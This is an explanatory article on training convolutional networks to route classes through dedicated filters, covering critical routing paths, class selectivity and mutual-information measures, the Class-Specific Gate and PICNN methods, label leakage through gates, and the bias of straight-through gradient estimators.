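# Training convolutional networks to route classes through dedicated filters

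## What is a class-specific filter, and how can one tell whether a network has them?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier made up mostly of filters, which are small learned pattern detectors. After ordinary training, most filters respond to images of several classes, and images of any one class activate many filters. A class-specific filter responds strongly to one class, or to a few, and weakly to the rest. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to produce such filters deliberately by changing the training objective or the architecture. They hope that a person could then see from the active filters why the network labelled an image "cat". Related work builds networks that choose a route through their channels for each image. Most of the founding papers appeared between 2018 and 2024.

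### How an image becomes a score

A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. The network slides it over the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function to each sum, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer holds dozens or hundreds of filters, and the filters of the next layer take all of its feature maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Each filter produces exactly one feature map, so the literature uses "channel" for either.

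Many convolutional networks end by averaging each of the last feature maps down to one number and computing a weighted sum of these numbers for every class. Suppose a network has two classes and three filters in its last convolutional layer, and a photo of a cat gives averaged responses of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. If the weights for "cat" are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, the cat score is 2.0 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.95. If the weights for "truck" are −0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, the truck score is −1.6 + 0.75 + 0.3 = −0.55. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, here about 92% for cat. The first filter is the main reason the network favors cat, since it adds 2.0 to the cat score and subtracts 1.6 from the truck score.

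Further down the network nobody can. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the score of class $n$ as a function of the feature maps $A^l$ of some layer $l$:

$$Z_n = W^L\big(\dots\,\alpha(W^{l+1} * A^l + b^{l+1})\dots\big) + b^L$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of each layer, $*$ is convolution, and $\alpha$ is the activation function applied after it. A filter in the last convolutional layer may be connected to each class score by a single weight. An early filter affects the scores only through all the later layers, which mix its output with the outputs of all the other filters in its layer.

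Early filters also detect features that have little to do with any particular class. In VGG-16, a standard 16-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, Yu and colleagues found that the low layers had learned colours and edges. In higher layers, a filter's average response differed more from class to class, and most filters in the high layers responded mainly to a single class. To test this, they picked one class at a time and kept only 52 of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers, choosing those with the largest product of average response and influence on the class score. Without retraining, the reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the others. This is a good result with about a tenth of the filters in those layers, but about half of the images such a network accepts on a balanced ten-class test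 set would be from the wrong class, because images of other classes outnumber those of its own nine to one.

### Entanglement, and why anyone would train against it

Filters and classes in a CNN usually have a many-to-many relation. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls this filter-class entanglement and counts it among the main obstacles to understanding a CNN. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a layer with $N$ filters has $2^N$ possible combinations of active filters, any of which might represent a class-level concept. That is too many to inspect in practice.

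This seems to conflict a little with what Yu and colleagues saw, since late filters that mostly serve one class do not sound very entangled. The explanation may partly be that a filter can respond most to cats and still respond a good deal to dogs. Selectivity also depends on how the network is trained. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each channel's responses during training. A large fraction of the channels were highly selective for a class in the networks trained without it, and selectivity was much lower in those trained with it. The degree of entanglement therefore varies between networks, and one has to measure it in each.

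*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) divides interpretability methods into passive and active. Passive methods try to extract an explanation from a trained network. Active methods change the architecture or the training to make the network easier to explain, most often by adding a term to the loss. Liang and colleagues favor active methods because passive ones can describe the entanglement between filters and classes but cannot reduce it. Guo and colleagues also worry that an explanation fitted after training may not faithfully capture what the network computes.

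According to the survey, people also want interpretability so they can catch failures where errors have serious consequences, meet legal and ethical demands such as the right to contest an automated decision, and gain scientific knowledge from models that outperform older ones. The survey adds that interpretability does not by itself make a model more reliable, so a network whose cat filters respond only to cats may still misclassify cats.

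Two observations by Liang and colleagues also suggest that the training can work. Late filters already lean towards classes, and filters overlap a lot in what they extract, which leaves room to reorganise them. In a close precedent, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) trained each filter in a high layer to represent one part of an object, without part annotations. Guo and colleagues object that such filters learn parts without regard to class. Someone also needs a separate tool to find out which concept each of these filters has learned, whereas a filter tied to a class is already labelled.

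### Reading paths out of a finished network

The passive method that later work kept returning to dates from 2018, when Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed to find, for each image, the few channels that the network's answer depends on. Their procedure freezes all the trained weights and attaches to every channel a gate $\lambda$, a number that multiplies the channel's output. For a single image $x$ it then searches for gates that solve

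$$\min_{\Lambda \ge 0}\; -\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_k \|\lambda_k\|_1$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, $q_i$ is the probability after gating, and $\lambda_k$ is the list of gates in layer $k$. The first term grows when gating changes the network's output. The second puts a price on every open gate, so gates that do not earn their keep drift to zero. Wang and colleagues set the price $\gamma$ at 0.05, start every gate at 1 and take 30 small gradient steps on that one image. Of all the settings along the way they keep the one with the lowest loss that leaves the top prediction unchanged. If there is none, all gates go back to 1. The channels whose gates stay open, linked layer by layer, form the critical data routing path.

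Two details matter for comparison with the training methods. First, the gates are set to reproduce the network's own prediction, even when it is wrong, without using the true label. Second, a gate can rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, to compensate for removed channels. In the methods that train class-specific filters, a gate usually stays between 0 and 1, so it can only weaken or block a channel.

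On VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Greedy pruning by the size of the weights or of the responses, which also had to preserve the top prediction, stopped with about 89% of the channels left. Wang and colleagues then switched off path channels in the full network. Removing the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, roughly one in 770 of all the network's channels, reduced top-1 accuracy by 33.84%. They also found more evidence that class information is concentrated in late layers. When they clustered images by the gates of one layer at a time, the clusters matched the true classes more closely in deeper layers.

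Each path belongs to a single image, though, not to a class. Within the ImageNet class for the tench, a fish, the paths fell into groups, such as one for fish seen from the side and another for anglers squatting with their catch. Describing the class as a whole requires averaging over images. *DRNet* (2019) averaged the gates of 100 images per class to get one list of channel importances for each class. To tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, it ran only the channels that mattered to at least one of them, on average about 33% of VGG-16's channels, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the paths of single images to detect manipulated inputs.

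Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021). For any given image, many channels in a ReLU network are inactive, meaning they output zero and contribute nothing to the answer. Switching off an active channel changes the inputs to the next layer, which can activate a channel that was inactive. The search may then keep that channel as "critical" because it helps restore the original output. To show how severe this problem can be, they wrote a pruning procedure that deliberately never removes inactive neurons. It preserved the network's response, and about 69% of the top tenth of neurons it selected had been inactive in the original network.

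Wang and colleagues' own method did much better, at about 8%, but only when the gates started at 1. With random starting values, the paths matched the originally active neurons less closely. The original paper started the gates at 1 without explaining why. Khakzar and colleagues prefer to rank neurons by how much they contribute to the intact network's answer, a measure that gives inactive neurons a score of zero by construction. I think their objection limits what a routing path can prove without invalidating routing paths altogether, because a small subnetwork that gives the same answer as the full network may not be the part that produced it.

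### Measuring how specific a filter is

The oldest measure in this literature is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, spell out the steps. Take one filter and one image, and average the feature map after the ReLU to a single number. Average that number over all test images of each class. Call the highest class average $\mu_{max}$ and the mean over all the other classes $\mu_{-max}$. Then

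$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if the filter never responds. A filter with a mean response of 0.9 to cats and 0.1 to the rest scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Equal responses to all classes give 0, and a response to cats alone gives 1.

If the filter also responds to dogs at 0.9, and to the other eight classes at 0.1, the mean over the nine non-cat classes rises to about 0.19 and the index falls to about 0.65. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the general form of this weakness, which is that a filter with a little information about every class gets a low score. The index can also be misleadingly high. A filter that fires for one cat photo in a hundred, and for nothing else, scores a perfect 1, even though an image that doesn't activate it is almost as likely to show a cat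 as any other image.

The mutual information score (MIS) of Liang and colleagues deals with that case. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For filter $k$ with averaged response $a_k$, and for each class $c$, they estimate the information that $a_k$ carries about the yes-or-no question "is this image of class $c$?". They keep the best class for each filter and average over the filters:

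$$MIS = \operatorname{mean}_k\, \max_c\, I(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c})$$

The filter that fires for one cat in a hundred would contribute about 0.002 on a balanced ten-class set, against a possible 0.325.

Neither measure shows whether the network needs the filter. Morcos and colleagues silenced channels one by one in ordinarily trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 the more selective channels tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.428). *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly reports that removing the most class-selective channels from a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. Leavitt and Morcos warn against reading too much into such tests, because silencing one of several channels that carry the same information has little effect even when that information is vital.

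Removing a class's filters all together gets around some of this, and Guo and colleagues built two measures on the idea. Let $g_c$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the filters assigned to class $c$, $A(x)$ the feature maps of the layer in question, and $h$ the rest of the network. Then, over $n$ test images,

$$ACC2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max h(g_c \odot A(x)) = y\big], \qquad ACC3 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max h((1-g_c) \odot A(x)) = y\big]$$

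where $\odot$ multiplies each feature map by its one or zero. ACC2, the own-filters accuracy, is the accuracy with only the class's own filters left. ACC3, the other-filters accuracy, is the accuracy with those filters gone, and a low value means that the network needed them. (ACC1 is plain accuracy with everything switched on.)

If the tester sets $c$ to the true label, the pattern of open channels can itself reveal that label, and ACC2 may be high even though the filters detect nothing. Guo and colleagues guard against this label leakage by drawing $c$ from the network's own predicted probabilities.

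Their baseline is also less informative than it seems. A standard network has no assignment of filters to classes, so they gave it a random one. Its ACC2 and ACC3 therefore measure the effect of keeping or removing arbitrary filters, and would probably be different with the filters that respond most to each class. Liang and colleagues did something closer to this in their removal test, where they removed the 10% of the standard network's filters with the largest average response to the class.

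### The ceiling on mutual information

MIS has a catch that makes raw scores treacherous. A filter cannot remove more uncertainty about a question than there was to begin with. In symbols, $I(a_k; \mathbf{1}_{y=c}) = H(\mathbf{1}_{y=c}) - H(\mathbf{1}_{y=c} \mid a_k)$, and since the last term is never negative, the information is at most the entropy of "this class or not". With $C$ balanced classes the answer is yes with probability $p = 1/C$, and the ceiling is

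$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For ten classes this is 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.325. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and it is also the unit that scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, the software routine behind Liang and colleagues' score, returns. More classes make "yes" rarer and the question easier to guess, so the ceiling drops:

| Balanced classes | Highest possible MIS (nats) |
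|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.0315 |
| 1,000 | 0.0079 |

Guo and colleagues' network, for instance, scores 0.243 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on the 100-class CIFAR-100, or about 75% and 46% of the respective ceilings. The ninefold drop in raw score therefore overstates the difference.

The ceiling can also be used to check published scores. For ImageNet, Liang and colleagues report an MIS of 0.6259 for their network and 0.5514 for the standard one, about 70 to 80 times the ceiling for 1,000 balanced classes. Measuring in bits would raise the ceiling only to about 0.011. These two scores cannot have come from the stated definition, so they are best left out of any comparison. Their CIFAR-10 scores, 0.1603 and 0.1119, are well below the ceiling for that dataset.

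The score also falls when classes share a filter. With ten classes, a filter that fires for every cat and dog and nothing else scores only about 0.186, even though it detects that two-class group perfectly. The estimates are also noisy. The scikit-learn routine, which works from the distances between neighbouring data points, replaces negative estimates with zero, and MIS then takes the largest of many such estimates for each filter. Both steps push the score upwards, which matters most when there are many classes and the maximum possible score is low.

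### Where the methods differ

The designer of a network with class-specific filters can assign filters to classes before training or have the network learn the assignment. Liang and colleagues fixed the assignment in one variant, for a small network with ten classes and 64 filters in its last convolutional layer. Each class got six filters to itself, and all classes shared the remaining four. Their main method instead learns a gate matrix with a row per class and a column per filter, so that a class can take as many filters as it needs and similar classes can share. Guo and colleagues also learn the assignment, arguing that nobody knows the right number of filters per class in advance. Sharing is necessary when there are more classes than filters, as in the ImageNet network of Liang and colleagues, which has 1,000 classes and 512 filters in its last convolutional layer.

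Methods also differ in which layers they act on. Liang and colleagues work on the last convolutional layer, and Guo and colleagues on a late one, typically the last, because class-level patterns appear there. Leavitt and Morcos used no gates and instead added the average selectivity index of all convolutional layers to the loss, with a sign that either encourages or discourages selectivity. They averaged within each layer first so that the wide late layers would not dominate the average. Specialising early layers could make the path from the first layer to the last readable, but it is more demanding. Cats and trucks both have edges, so if no two classes may share an edge detector, the network has to learn the same detector many times.

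Gates can be set by the class label or computed from the image. Liang and colleagues' method uses the label during training, so an image of a cat opens the gates in the cat row. At test time there is no label, and the network runs without gates. Gates computed from the image work the same way in training and in use. *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with parallel paths and gates of this kind, which weight the connections between the paths. It plots the gates for a hummingbird against green, a hummingbird against blue and an electric ray in water, and reports that the routing at each depth followed the features represented at that depth. Such gates need no label and cannot leak one. But two images of hummingbirds can take different routes, and a shared blue background might affect the routing as much as a shared class.

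## How can a gate chosen by the class label teach filters to specialise?

During part of training, a Class-Specific Gate blocks most of the channels in a network's last layer, and each image's true label determines which channels stay open. The network has to classify the image using only those channels. In 2020, Liang and colleagues took the idea from stem cells, which develop into specialised cells as an organism grows. Earlier researchers had given classes their own filters to raise accuracy, but they fixed the assignment in advance and gave every class the same number of filters. With the Class-Specific Gate, the network learns the assignment together with its weights.

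### Two paths through one network

The method runs a single network in two ways. On the standard path, an image passes through all the layers unchanged by gates. The gated path uses the same layers and weights, but multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by a gate before the classifier. The gates come from the gate matrix $G$, which has one row for each of the $C$ classes and one column for each of the $K$ filters. For an image with label $y$, the entry $G_y^k$ multiplies feature map $k$.

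In the ideal case, every column of $G$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, which opens each filter to exactly one class. Liang and colleagues call a network's filters ideally class-specific if, with some matrix of this kind, the gated path classifies about as well as the standard path. Their original training problem was

$$\min_\theta\; CE(y\,\|\,\tilde y_\theta) \;+\; \lambda_1 \min_G\, CE(y\,\|\,\tilde y_\theta^G)$$

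where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\tilde y_\theta$ for the predicted probabilities on the standard path and $\tilde y_\theta^G$ for those on the gated path. $CE$ is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, and the inner minimum runs over all matrices with one 1 per column.

This is hard to solve as it stands. Several classes often share a high-level feature, as cars and trucks share wheels, so a strict one-class rule does not suit every filter. Gradient descent also can't directly optimise a matrix of zeros and ones, because it works by changing values a little at a time. Ten classes and 64 filters already allow $10^{64}$ matrices, which is too many to try them all.

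The relaxed version lets each gate take any value between 0 and 1, on condition that the largest value in every column is exactly 1. Each filter is therefore fully open to at least one class. Without that condition, training could halve all the gates and double the filters' responses, which would make the matrix look sparser and change nothing on the gated path. The full loss then has three terms:

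$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{std}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{gate}} + \lambda_2\, \psi\big(\max(0,\, \|G\|_1 - g)\big)$$

The standard loss $L_{\text{std}}$ is the cross-entropy on the standard path, and it keeps the network accurate without gates. The gated loss $L_{\text{gate}}$ is the cross-entropy on the gated path, which is low when the open channels are enough to recognise the class. The last term is a sparsity penalty, in which $\|G\|_1$ is the sum of the entries in the matrix and $g$ is a cap on that sum. The penalty is zero until the sum exceeds the cap, then grows with the excess, and $\psi$ can be the absolute value or another norm. Every column contains a 1, so the sum is at least $K$, and $g$ must be too.

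The choice of $g$ decides how much sharing the matrix allows. For ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues give bounds for the average gate that are both 0.1, which means they set $g$ to 64, the number of filters. Only a matrix with a single 1 in each column meets that cap, and the trained matrix reached an average of 0.1000. In this experiment, then, the relaxation helped the search, but the result was still the strict ideal. Another network, trained on six animal classes from the PASCAL VOC photo collection, had a looser cap. The gates for each of its 2,048 filters could add up to 1.2 on average, and the trained gates came close to that limit.

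### The training loop

Training alternates between the two paths by epoch, an epoch being one pass through the training images. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three was gated. In a standard epoch the loop updates the weights with the standard loss and leaves $G$ alone. In a gated epoch it does the following for each batch of images:

1. Predict the classes through the gated path, using for each image the row of $G$ that belongs to its label.
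2. Add up the gated loss and the sparsity penalty.
3. Move $G$ a small step against the gradient of that sum.
4. Divide each column of $G$ by its largest entry.
5. Set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
6. Update the weights $\theta$ with the gradient of the same sum.

Take three classes (cat, dog, truck), two filters and a cap of 2.5, and suppose that the matrix is currently

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

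The total is 3.1, so the penalty is active. If $\psi$ is the absolute value, the penalty lowers every entry by the same amount, say 0.2, which is a much larger step than in practice. Suppose also that the gated loss happens not to move the gates this time. The first column drops to 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, and division by 0.8 turns it into 1, 0.5, 0.125. The second drops to −0.1, −0.1, 0.8, and after division and clipping it is 0, 0, 1. The total is now 2.625, still above the cap. A second update of the same size gives

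$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.375 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a total of 2.375, and the penalty switches off. The first filter is now fully open to cats, partly open to dogs and closed to trucks.

Subtracting the same amount from every gate shrinks small gates proportionally more, and the division then restores the largest gate to 1. Weak links between filters and classes therefore disappear first. The gated loss counteracts this wherever larger gate values would help the network recognise the class.

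The division can shrink gates even when the penalty is off. If the gated loss raises the largest gate in a column from 1 to 1.05, dividing by 1.05 shrinks all the others by about 5%. Liang and colleagues blame this step for the result on ImageNet, where the cap allowed each filter's gates to add up to 100 on average, but after training they added up to about 1.6. With 1,000 classes and 256 images in a batch, any given class is missing from roughly three batches in four, so most gates probably shrank far more often than the loss pushed them to open. Across all 512 filters, the gates added up to about 820, so more than 150 of the 1,000 classes cannot have had even one fully open filter.

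Liang and colleagues found that running both paths on every batch and adding the losses converges poorly, because the gates block most of the channels and the gradient through the gated path is then much weaker than the gradient through the standard path. Alternating between the paths gives the gated path whole epochs without competition from the stronger gradient. With alternation, accuracy swings up and down early in training, but in their test it ended slightly higher than with the simultaneous scheme.

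At test time there is no label to pick a row of $G$, so the network uses only the standard path, and any specialisation that remains must be in the filters themselves. The matrix is still useful as a table of which filters belong to which class.

### Why filters for different classes become nearly orthogonal

The pressure on a dog filter to stop responding to cats comes from the standard epochs. On the gated path, the gate blocks the dog filter on cat photos, so its response has no effect on the loss and the gradient does not change the filter. But gated training also gives the dog filter a large positive weight in the dog score. If the filter also responds to cats, cat photos raise the dog score on the standard path, and the standard loss corrects this by reducing either the response or the weight.

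Liang and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. A filter's response is the inner product of its weights and a patch of features from the previous layer. Let $V_c$ be the space spanned by the features of class $c$. A filter assigned to another class should respond to $c$ as little as possible, because the two paths would otherwise give different outputs. Its weights therefore end up nearly perpendicular to $V_c$. A filter assigned to $c$ should respond to $c$ as strongly as possible, so its weights lie nearly within $V_c$. The two filters are therefore nearly orthogonal.

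The loss doesn't compare the outputs of the two paths, though. It makes them similar only indirectly, by training both to match the labels. The argument also applies one requirement to the cat filter and another to the dog filter, but each filter should meet both. Suppose that cats produce the feature vector (3, 1) and dogs produce (1, 3). A cat filter with weights (3, −1) gives 8 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a dog filter with weights (−1, 3) gives 0 and 8. These filters separate the classes perfectly, but the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6, whereas orthogonal filters would have a cosine of 0. They would be orthogonal if the feature vectors were too, for example (1, 0) and (0, 1). Near-orthogonal filters therefore require the earlier layers to separate the features of different classes, which can happen because the same training adjusts those layers too.

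Liang and colleagues measured filter similarity in a ResNet-20 and in AlexNet, an older and wider network, using the variant with a fixed gate matrix. In AlexNet, each class had 25 filters to itself and all classes shared six more. They computed the cosine between the weights of every pair of filters. In the gated networks, similar filters mostly belonged to the same class, while in the standard networks the similarities were scattered. They then took the filters that responded most to each class and compared them across classes. In both architectures, the average similarity was about half that in the standard network. This supports the general tendency, but filters that point in opposite directions also lower the average, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the filters are closer to orthogonal. Less overlap also means less redundancy, since a filter orthogonal to all the filters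 of another group cannot be a weighted sum of them.

Liang and colleagues also compared each class's average filter responses with the rows of the gate matrix in the ResNet-20 with learned gates. For correctly classified images, the responses were closest in direction to the class's own row. For misclassified images, they also resembled the rows of related classes, such as trucks for cars and planes for ships. The researchers suspect that shared filters cause these mistakes. That is odd, because this network's gate matrix had almost no sharing. A filter can evidently respond to both cars and trucks even when its gate is open to only one.

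### How a gate can give the answer away

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and truck, and two filters that output 1 for every image. The gates are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for trucks, so on the gated path the classifier receives (1, 0) for every cat photo and (0, 1) for every truck photo. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two gated outputs, and let the cat score be $5a_1 - 5a_2$ and the truck score the reverse. The network then gives the correct class a probability of 99.995% without using any information from the image. The gate matrix is as sparse as the rules allow, so the gated loss and the sparsity penalty are both nearly zero. Guo and colleagues guard against this label leakage when they compute own-filters accuracy, but here it undermines the training itself.

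On the standard path these filters produce (1, 1) for every image, both scores are 0 and the network is right half of the time. The standard loss therefore protects the Class-Specific Gate from total collapse. It does not rule out a mixture, however. Let each filter output 1.2 for its own class and 1 for the other:

| Cat photo | Filter outputs reaching the classifier | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
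| Gated path | 1.2 and 0 | above 99.99% |
| Standard path | 1.2 and 1 | 88% |
| Standard path, classifier weights tripled | 1.2 and 1 | 99.8% |

Both losses can become very small here even though the cat filter responds to trucks 83% as strongly as to cats and has a class selectivity index of only 0.09. A low gated loss is therefore poor evidence that the filters have specialised.

Guo and colleagues saw something like this leak in practice. Their method also trains a standard path with the same weights, but when they let the true label choose the gates, the gated loss quickly dropped to zero, so the standard path evidently did not prevent the leak. In the Class-Specific Gate, the leak may grow during gated epochs, when the standard loss is absent, and shrink in the standard epochs that follow.

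Liang and colleagues measured mutual information without gates, so leakage could not raise the scores, and on CIFAR-10 their filters still scored higher than those of a standard network. Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they trained the Class-Specific Gate, but their version also lost so much accuracy that poor settings may explain the result. On balance, the method probably does make filters specialise, though with less pressure than its loss function suggests.

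*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masks that depend on an example's label but act only on the gradients in the backward pass. The label therefore determines which part of the network learns from the example. The masks don't change the activations, so they don't reveal the label to the classifier.

### PICNN: probabilities and pseudo-labels

PICNN, the method of Guo and colleagues, keeps the two paths and the shared classifier but changes how the gates come about. In place of $G$ it has a matrix $P$ of probabilities, where $p_{c,k}$ is the chance that filter $k$ is open to class $c$. For each training image, the network first runs the standard path and obtains a list of class probabilities $y_1$. It draws a pseudo-label $\tilde y$ at random according to those probabilities, so a class with a probability of 70% comes up 70% of the time. Then it takes row $\tilde y$ of $P$ and tosses a biased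 coin for every filter:

$$z_k \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_{\tilde y, k})$$

A filter with $z_k = 1$ passes its feature map unchanged, and one with $z_k = 0$ passes only zeros. The classifier turns the masked maps into a second prediction $y_2$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y, y_1) + \lambda\, H(y, y_2)$$

where $H$ is again the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is 2 by default. Both predictions have to match the true label $y$. The two losses act together on every batch, without alternating epochs.

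The coin tosses are independent, so a filter can belong to several classes or to none, even though Guo and colleagues describe one cluster of filters per class. They used 128 filters for CIFAR-10, or 12.8 per class.

At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 10%, so the pseudo-label is right one time in ten and the pattern of open channels contains no information about the true label. In the toy example with two constant filters, the classifier would now do no better than chance on the gated path, and the loss could fall only if the filters began to detect something. Guo and colleagues report that the gated loss did not collapse after they switched to pseudo-labels.

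The protection weakens as the network improves. When the standard path gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the pseudo-label is nearly always correct, and the mask again identifies the class. By default, PICNN also starts from weights trained on ImageNet, so the early phase is probably short. Training would leave the filters that output 1.2 and 1 unchanged, because the standard path recognises the cat, the mask opens the cat filter, and the gated path gives the same answer.

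This also affects the scores. Own-filters accuracy can be close to plain accuracy simply because the mask repeats the network's own prediction. Removing the cat filter from the toy network instead leaves only the truck filter, so the answer is always wrong. These barely selective filters would therefore get the ideal result on both measures, with high own-filters accuracy and other-filters accuracy near zero. The mutual information score avoids this problem because it uses no mask.

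The leak would be hard to remove completely because it is part of the reason gating lowers the loss. PICNN has no sparsity penalty, so if every entry of $P$ were 1, the gated path would be identical to the standard path and the loss would include no penalty for this. Training closes gates only where a mask tied to the predicted class improves the second prediction, because a mask with no information about the class would only discard features.

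### The gradient trick and its bias

A coin toss gives gradient descent no useful slope. If the random number behind the toss stays the same, a slightly larger $p$ nearly always gives the same outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore rewrite the outcome as

$$z = p + \eta, \qquad \eta = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } p \ge \epsilon \\ -p & \text{if } p < \epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\eta$ is 0.7 and $z$ is 1. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, $\eta$ is −0.3 and $z$ is 0. The outcome is 1 with probability $p$, as it should be. They then treat $\eta$ as a constant, which makes the derivative of $z$ with respect to $p$ equal to 1.

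They present this as a new reparameterisation trick. In an ordinary reparameterisation, the noise does not depend on the parameter being differentiated. For example, one can write a normally distributed variable as $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ and differentiate with respect to $\mu$ while holding $\epsilon$ fixed. Here, however, $\eta$ contains $p$. Differentiating $\eta$ as well gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which is the true slope of a step everywhere except at the jump.

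The trick amounts to ignoring the random draw in the backward pass, which is a much older method. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it the straight-through estimator. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016) applies this rule to gates drawn from a Bernoulli distribution, treating the derivative of the sample with respect to its probability as 1. PICNN handles the pseudo-label draw the same way, so gradients from the gated loss also reach the standard path's prediction.

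Guo and colleagues preferred their trick to Gumbel-Softmax, a common alternative, because Gumbel-Softmax is biased. It adds random noise to the score of each option, then applies a softmax with a "temperature" instead of making a hard choice of the highest score. The result is close to a hard choice at low temperatures and a smooth blend at high ones. Because a blend is not a real sample, the gradient is somewhat wrong on average.

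But the straight-through estimator is biased too. Let $f(z)$ be the loss as a function of one gate. The expected loss is $p f(1) + (1-p) f(0)$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$f(1) - f(0)$$

The straight-through estimator gives, on average,

$$p f'(1) + (1-p) f'(0)$$

The two agree if $f$ is a straight line and generally differ if it curves. For example, if $f(z) = (z - 0.45)^2$, the loss is 0.2025 with the gate closed and 0.3025 with it open. The true slope is therefore 0.1, and training should close the gate. The straight-through average is $2(p - 0.45)$, which is zero at $p = 0.45$, so training settles there and leaves the gate open 45% of the time.

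*What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) discusses the same kind of problem, with the constant close to 0.5. Earlier work had shown that Gumbel-Softmax fails on this problem, and a straight-through estimator also failed when tested. Bengio and colleagues themselves called the straight-through estimator "clearly a biased estimator". They add that it has the right sign for a single layer of gates, but in the example above it has the wrong sign whenever $p$ is below 0.45. The claim that PICNN avoids bias by avoiding Gumbel-Softmax is therefore wrong.

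Bias need not do much harm, though. Bengio and colleagues also derived an unbiased estimator, which multiplies the whole loss by the difference between the gate's outcome and its probability. In a small gated network for handwritten digits, the straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased version. The unbiased version may have done worse because it is noisier. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), unbiased estimators of this type vary far too much from one draw to the next unless carefully corrected, while straight-through estimators vary little.

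Guo and colleagues compared the two methods in PICNN, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Bernoulli masks and Gumbel-Softmax gave almost the same plain accuracy (0.951 and 0.950), own-filters accuracy (0.948 and 0.946) and mutual information (0.243 and 0.240). But other-filters accuracy was 0.333 with Bernoulli masks and 0.910 with Gumbel-Softmax, so the Gumbel-Softmax network hardly needed the filters assigned to a class.

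Bias is an unlikely cause of that gap, because they set the temperature to 0.01. Lower temperatures reduce bias and increase variance, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity in Machine Learning* (2021) and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explain. At a temperature of 0.01, a choice between two options produces a noticeable gradient in at most about one draw in 40, and that gradient can be very large. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which introduced the method, recommends starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually.

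The number of filters per class may also have differed. If Gumbel-Softmax assigned each filter to one class, a class had about 13 of the 128 filters on average. Bernoulli masks sample each filter independently, so they can assign a class many more, and removing more filters does more damage. The comparison is a reason to prefer Bernoulli masks to Gumbel-Softmax at this temperature, but it does not show that the gradient estimator caused the difference.

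### Gates in 2025 and 2026

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists the Class-Specific Gate among the methods for making CNN filters interpretable. Newer designs still tie filters to classes, but they tend to omit the gate chosen by the true label.

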